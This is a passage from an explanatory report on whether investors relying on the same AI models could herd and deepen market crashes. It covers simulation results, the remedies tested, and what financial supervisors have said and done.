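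These simulations can't be used to estimate how often any of this would happen on a real exchange. The researchers decide how many AI agents take part, and nearly all the other traders either trade at random or are left out. A professional who noticed that AI agents were all buying could sell to them, but no simulation here includes such a trader.

The accurate prices are the result least likely to carry over to real markets. Gemini 3 Flash could calculate the share's value by dividing 3 by 0.05. A real company's value depends on future profits, so a model has to make a judgment about it, and all the investors who use that model may share that judgment.

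## What could keep opinions varied?

When investors who rely on the same AI model all misjudge a share's value, anyone who judges it better can make money by trading against them. This gives markets some protection against shared errors without any new rule, as long as somebody with enough money disagrees.

### Betting against AI users

Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, expects individual investors who use chatbots to apply sound methods, but all in the same way and without knowing when the methods stop working. When they are wrong, they will be "wrong together". Alsahli tells fund managers that professionals who recognize these shared errors will profit, especially in markets where individuals do most of the trading.

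The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Xiaoxue He found that shares sold heavily by retail investors recovered within days, a pattern a contrarian could exploit, but the statistical evidence was weak. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes a study in which a neural network learned to predict 71 percent of mutual funds' decisions to buy, sell or hold a stock. The 29 percent it missed were more closely linked to beating the market. That suggests independent judgment improves returns, but unpredictable trades may also come from managers with better information. The study also doesn't show that AI users were on the losing side.

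If many contrarians spot the same mistake, their profit will shrink, but prices should become more accurate. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* found a similar decline in profit among AI-driven hedge funds, whose lead of about half a percentage point a month disappeared after 2017.

A bigger problem is that contrarians can run out of money before the price corrects. In a made-up example, a share worth 100 dollars trades at 125 because AI users overrate it. A fund with 10 million dollars of capital borrows 80,000 shares and sells them. If the price falls to 100, the fund makes 2 million dollars. If the price goes to 175 first, the fund is down 4 million, or 40 percent of its capital. Its clients may leave, and its broker may demand more collateral. If it has to buy the shares back then, its purchases push the price even higher. Waiting is also expensive, because a borrowing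 fee of 10 percent a year would use up the whole gain in two years.

Managers also know that Tiger Management lost its clients by refusing to buy technology shares in the dot-com boom. Betting against the whole market is harder still, because there is no similar, fairly priced asset to buy as protection. Fewer investors now look for mispriced shares. Alsahli notes that index funds held 55 percent of American fund assets at the end of 2025, up from 34 percent in 2016. That may leave more profit for the remaining stock pickers, but they have less money to correct prices with.

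Contrarians are better protection against shared pessimism than against a bubble, because they can buy a cheap share without having to borrow it.

### A simulated market for AI wealth advice

Another approach is to change how AI advisers work. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested several ways to do this in a simulated market where thousands of clients each have an AI agent managing their savings. The agents are formulas that imitate the behavior of language models.

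Each day, an agent forms an opinion of 20 stocks. Part of the opinion is common to all AI models, part is common to users of the same model, and part depends on the client. The agent also expects recent price trends to continue. It shifts the client's money toward the stocks it rates highly, but only on days when the client talks to it. Clients do so more often after big price moves.

Two automatic rules run every day whether or not the client talks to the agent. Half of the agents cut their clients' stock holdings when recent volatility rises above a target. Three in ten halve the holdings once a client's savings have fallen 15 percent from their peak. The agents' orders then move prices in proportion to the square root of their size, so an order four times as large moves the price twice as far. The effect fades over the following weeks.

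Kohli took the underlying returns from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and the models' market shares from September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use. At those shares, two random clients have a 66 percent chance of using the same provider. Kohli also assumed that 40 percent of the variation in opinions is personal to the client, and that 48 percent of the rest is common to all models, a figure based on Ross and colleagues' experiments. The correlation between two clients' opinions is then

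0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49

By the averaging formula, millions of such clients count as about two independent investors. Dividing them evenly among a huge number of providers would raise that to only 3.5, because the opinions from different models still overlap.

Kohli mainly measures how far the agents' trading pushes down the whole market in one of the worst weeks in a hundred. The fall was 0.6 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.4 percent at 5 percent, and 2.2 percent at 15 percent. These are scenarios, because nobody knows the real share. The falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a conventional automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the problem.

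### Why one dominant model didn't sink the market

The market's falls were no larger when most clients used one model. An agent that prefers one stock to another sells one to buy the other, so its client has as much money in the market as before. When many agents share an opinion, they crowd into the same stocks. When Kohli made agents act more strongly on their opinions, the largest moves in individual stocks grew from 3.9 to 4.9 percent, but the market's fall in a very bad week hardly changed. The whole market fell when the automatic rules made many agents sell all their stocks at once.

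Crowding even softened those falls slightly, because of the square-root rule. Under this rule, one unit of selling lowers a stock's price by 1 if the stock has no backlog of orders, but by only 0.27 if it already has 4 units of net buying, and by 0.24 if it has 4 units of net selling. When Kohli made price moves proportional to orders instead, this effect mostly disappeared, but a dominant model still didn't make the falls worse.

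The result depends partly on how Kohli built the agents. Their opinions are mostly about which stocks are better than others, and each client has a fixed baseline share of savings in stocks, between 30 and 90 percent. Millions of people could get advice from a real model to sell all their stocks.

Kohli came closer to that case by feeding agents false bad news for five days. The table shows how far the market fell as a result.

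| Agents that received the false news | Fall in the market |
|---|---|
| All agents | 1.22% |
| Users of a provider with 80% of clients | 1.05% |
| Users of a provider with 40% of clients | 0.67% |
| Users of a provider with 10% of clients | 0.19% |

Concentration matters here because an error in one company's model does more than five times as much damage when that company has 80 percent of clients as when it has 10 percent. But if every model treats the false news as true, splitting clients equally among ten providers doesn't help, and the market falls 1.28 percent.

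### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy in the same simulated markets, with the same clients and underlying returns. The last column shows the change in clients' yearly return after adjusting for risk and trading costs.

| Remedy | Change in the market's fall in a very bad week | Change in clients' return (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Divide clients equally among ten providers | 0% | +0.03 |
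| Make the advice much more personal | +6% | +0.41 |
| Add a lot of random variation to agents' opinions | +12% | −2.26 |
| Spread trades over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Give the automatic rules different settings for different clients | −52% | −0.02 |
| Cap the agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% | 0.00 |
| Combine the previous three | −63% | +0.36 |

The remedies that made opinions more varied either left the worst falls unchanged or made them slightly worse. Random variation was the most expensive, because the agents traded their clients' whole portfolios about 11 times a year. However, more personal advice reduced crowding in individual stocks by about 15 percent among agents that acted strongly on their opinions.

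The successful remedies changed when and how the agents sold. Giving agents different settings worked best against selling triggered by volatility, because all agents see the same jump in volatility and would otherwise sell together. Spreading trades out worked best against selling triggered by losses, which comes in large blocks.

The remedies seem to cost clients little, though the estimates are imprecise. In shorter tests under 14 other sets of assumptions, the combined remedy always cut the worst falls by 59 to 70 percent. Clients' returns changed by between −1.0 and +2.7 percentage points a year, and none of those changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The averages could also hide losses for some clients, such as those whose agents sell last in a crash. A tighter version of the cap reduced the worst falls by 59 percent but restricted trading on more than half of all days,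 compared with 0.7 percent of days when Kohli combined the looser cap with the other two remedies.

Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10 percent of the market.

| Episode | Actual fall | Extra fall with AI agents (percentage points) | Extra fall with the combined remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| 2011 | 18.8% | +1.8 | +0.3 |
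| 2020 | 39.7% | +8.6 | +2.5 |

The agents made the fast crash of 2020 much worse. In the long decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the market fell slightly less.

The agents are the only traders in the simulation who make decisions. Other traders, such as contrarians, could soften these falls by buying, or deepen them by selling first. In one test, Kohli made buyers harder to find in a panic, and one of three simulated markets collapsed, though none did with the combined remedy. The study measures falls within days, so it can't show whether any remedy would stop a bubble from growing for years.

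### What supervisors have said and done

In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, listed market correlations among AI's main risks to financial stability. Kohli cites similar warnings from the International Monetary Fund in 2024, and from the Bank of England and IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, in 2025.

Supervisors have little data on whether AI makes markets move together. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey with 28 responses, nearly all from national authorities. Most collect data on AI use, but few collect anything on whether it makes markets move together. Fewer than half collect data every year, and none more often. The Board found little empirical evidence so far that AI-driven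 correlations affect markets, and said that direct measures, such as how AI models interact or behave in stress tests, don't exist yet. It suggested that authorities work with academics, and cited Cheng, Lin and Zhao's study of ChatGPT outages as an early example of a useful method.

These surveys mainly cover financial institutions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a share and then buys it through a broker looks like any other customer, so the investors most likely to use the same model are the hardest for supervisors to identify.

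Supervisors became more active in 2026. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that the committee expects AI risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in April the Bank told Parliament it was simulating herding that could deepen a sell-off, and rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach.

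In a June speech, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned of a "market meltdown" if AI agents all respond to the same signal at once (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). She said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). But the AI heading in the summary of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, is about cyber and operational risks.

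The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published for comment in June, proposes 12 practices for financial firms and warns that relying on common models could lead to herding. Firms are free to ignore the practices, which the Board doesn't intend as an international standard.

None of these documents contains a binding rule to keep investors' opinions or AI agents' trades from becoming too similar. Authorities the Board interviewed in 2025 preferred to rely on existing rules, which apply whatever technology a firm uses, unless AI-specific rules become necessary.

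### Counting models

The Financial Stability Board suggests counting how many institutions use each popular AI model. The count would show how far one model's failure could spread. In Kohli's simulation, that spread depended heavily on the provider's share of clients.

A count is a much weaker guide to ordinary trading. Li and Bandyopadhyay's experiments showed that a model's share of agents can differ widely from its share of orders. Kohli simulated 240 markets with different settings and tested whether measures from the first half of each simulation could forecast the worst falls in the second half. The concentration of providers forecast them no better than guessing the average. An index based on the agents' total orders, recent volatility and the effect of orders on prices explained 56 percent of the differences between markets, on a logarithmic scale. The simulated markets follow Kohli's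 own formulas, so nobody knows how well the index would do in a real one.

Counting the models in use is also hard, because several chatbots can run on the same underlying model, and some firms that modify a supplier's model report it as their own while others don't. Supervisors could measure orders without seeing anyone's account if each platform added up its clients' trades and shared only the total, with some random noise to protect privacy. In Kohli's tests, a trading cap based on these noisy totals worked as well as one based on exact figures when the totals covered at least a million clients.

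### Testing models as a group

Several central banks have started to test how AI agents behave together. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization of central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (2026), which will put language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The European Central Bank ran a smaller test in which AI agents decided whether to pull their money out of a fund, and compared language models with simpler programs that learn by trial and error.

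The best argument for group tests is that Saxena and colleagues' six-model market produced bubbles in about half of its runs, which nobody could have predicted by testing each model alone. But the results soon go out of date. Two versions of Llama behaved completely differently in Ouyang and Sui's markets, and the Financial Stability Board notes that suppliers may change a model without adequate notice, so supervisors would have to repeat the tests after every major update. Group tests can show that models sell together, but someone still has to decide how to respond.

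### Asking for the case against

Investors could ask an AI model to argue against its own recommendation. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing*, a report listed by the CFA Institute, covers related methods such as changing the prompt and comparing models.

There is no good evidence that asking an AI for opposing arguments would make investors' opinions more varied. If a million people ask one model for the case against Nvidia, they may all read the same three objections, much as Treynor's students all heard the same two hints about the bean jar. Suppose AI users overvalue a share by 15 dollars, and the objections persuade each of them to lower their estimate by 10. Their shared error shrinks to 5 dollars, but they disagree as much as before. If their estimates had been right, the same objections would have led them to undervalue the share by 10 dollars.

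The closest evidence on prompts is mixed. Ouyang and Sui reduced bubbles by telling agents to pay more attention to value, but Balasubramaniam and colleagues found that telling their model to answer as a professional investor removed little of its optimism. Asking a different model, or a person who has studied the company, is more likely than changing the prompt to produce an objection that other investors haven't already read.

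### Circuit breakers

American exchanges already halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. Kohli's simulation includes such a limit, but it rarely mattered because the agents caused harm well before the market had fallen 7 percent. The limit began to take effect only when all the agents used automatic selling rules and prices moved in proportion to orders, and even then on just 0.32 percent of days. Limits on the AI agents' own trading took effect earlier and worked much better.

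A circuit breaker's trading halt gives buyers time to find out why others are selling. The temporary rebound during the futures halt of October 20, 1987 suggests this can help. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. A circuit breaker also does nothing while a bubble is growing, since it responds only to falls.

### Disclosing the use of AI

The Financial Stability Board's 2026 draft treats poor disclosure of AI use as a risk to customers, who may not understand a decision or be able to challenge it. Disclosure could also help other traders. AI-driven orders, like the portfolio insurers' selling in 1987, should distort prices less when other traders recognize them.

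Nobody has tested this kind of disclosure in a market with AI orders. Trades placed by AI agents would be fairly easy to label, but people who read a chatbot's answer and then place their own order would be hard to identify. Disclosure can also help the wrong traders, like those who sold ahead of the funds using portfolio insurance in October 1987. Publishing the AI agents' total orders after a delay would make it harder to trade ahead of them, but the information would come too late to help buyers on the day of a crash.
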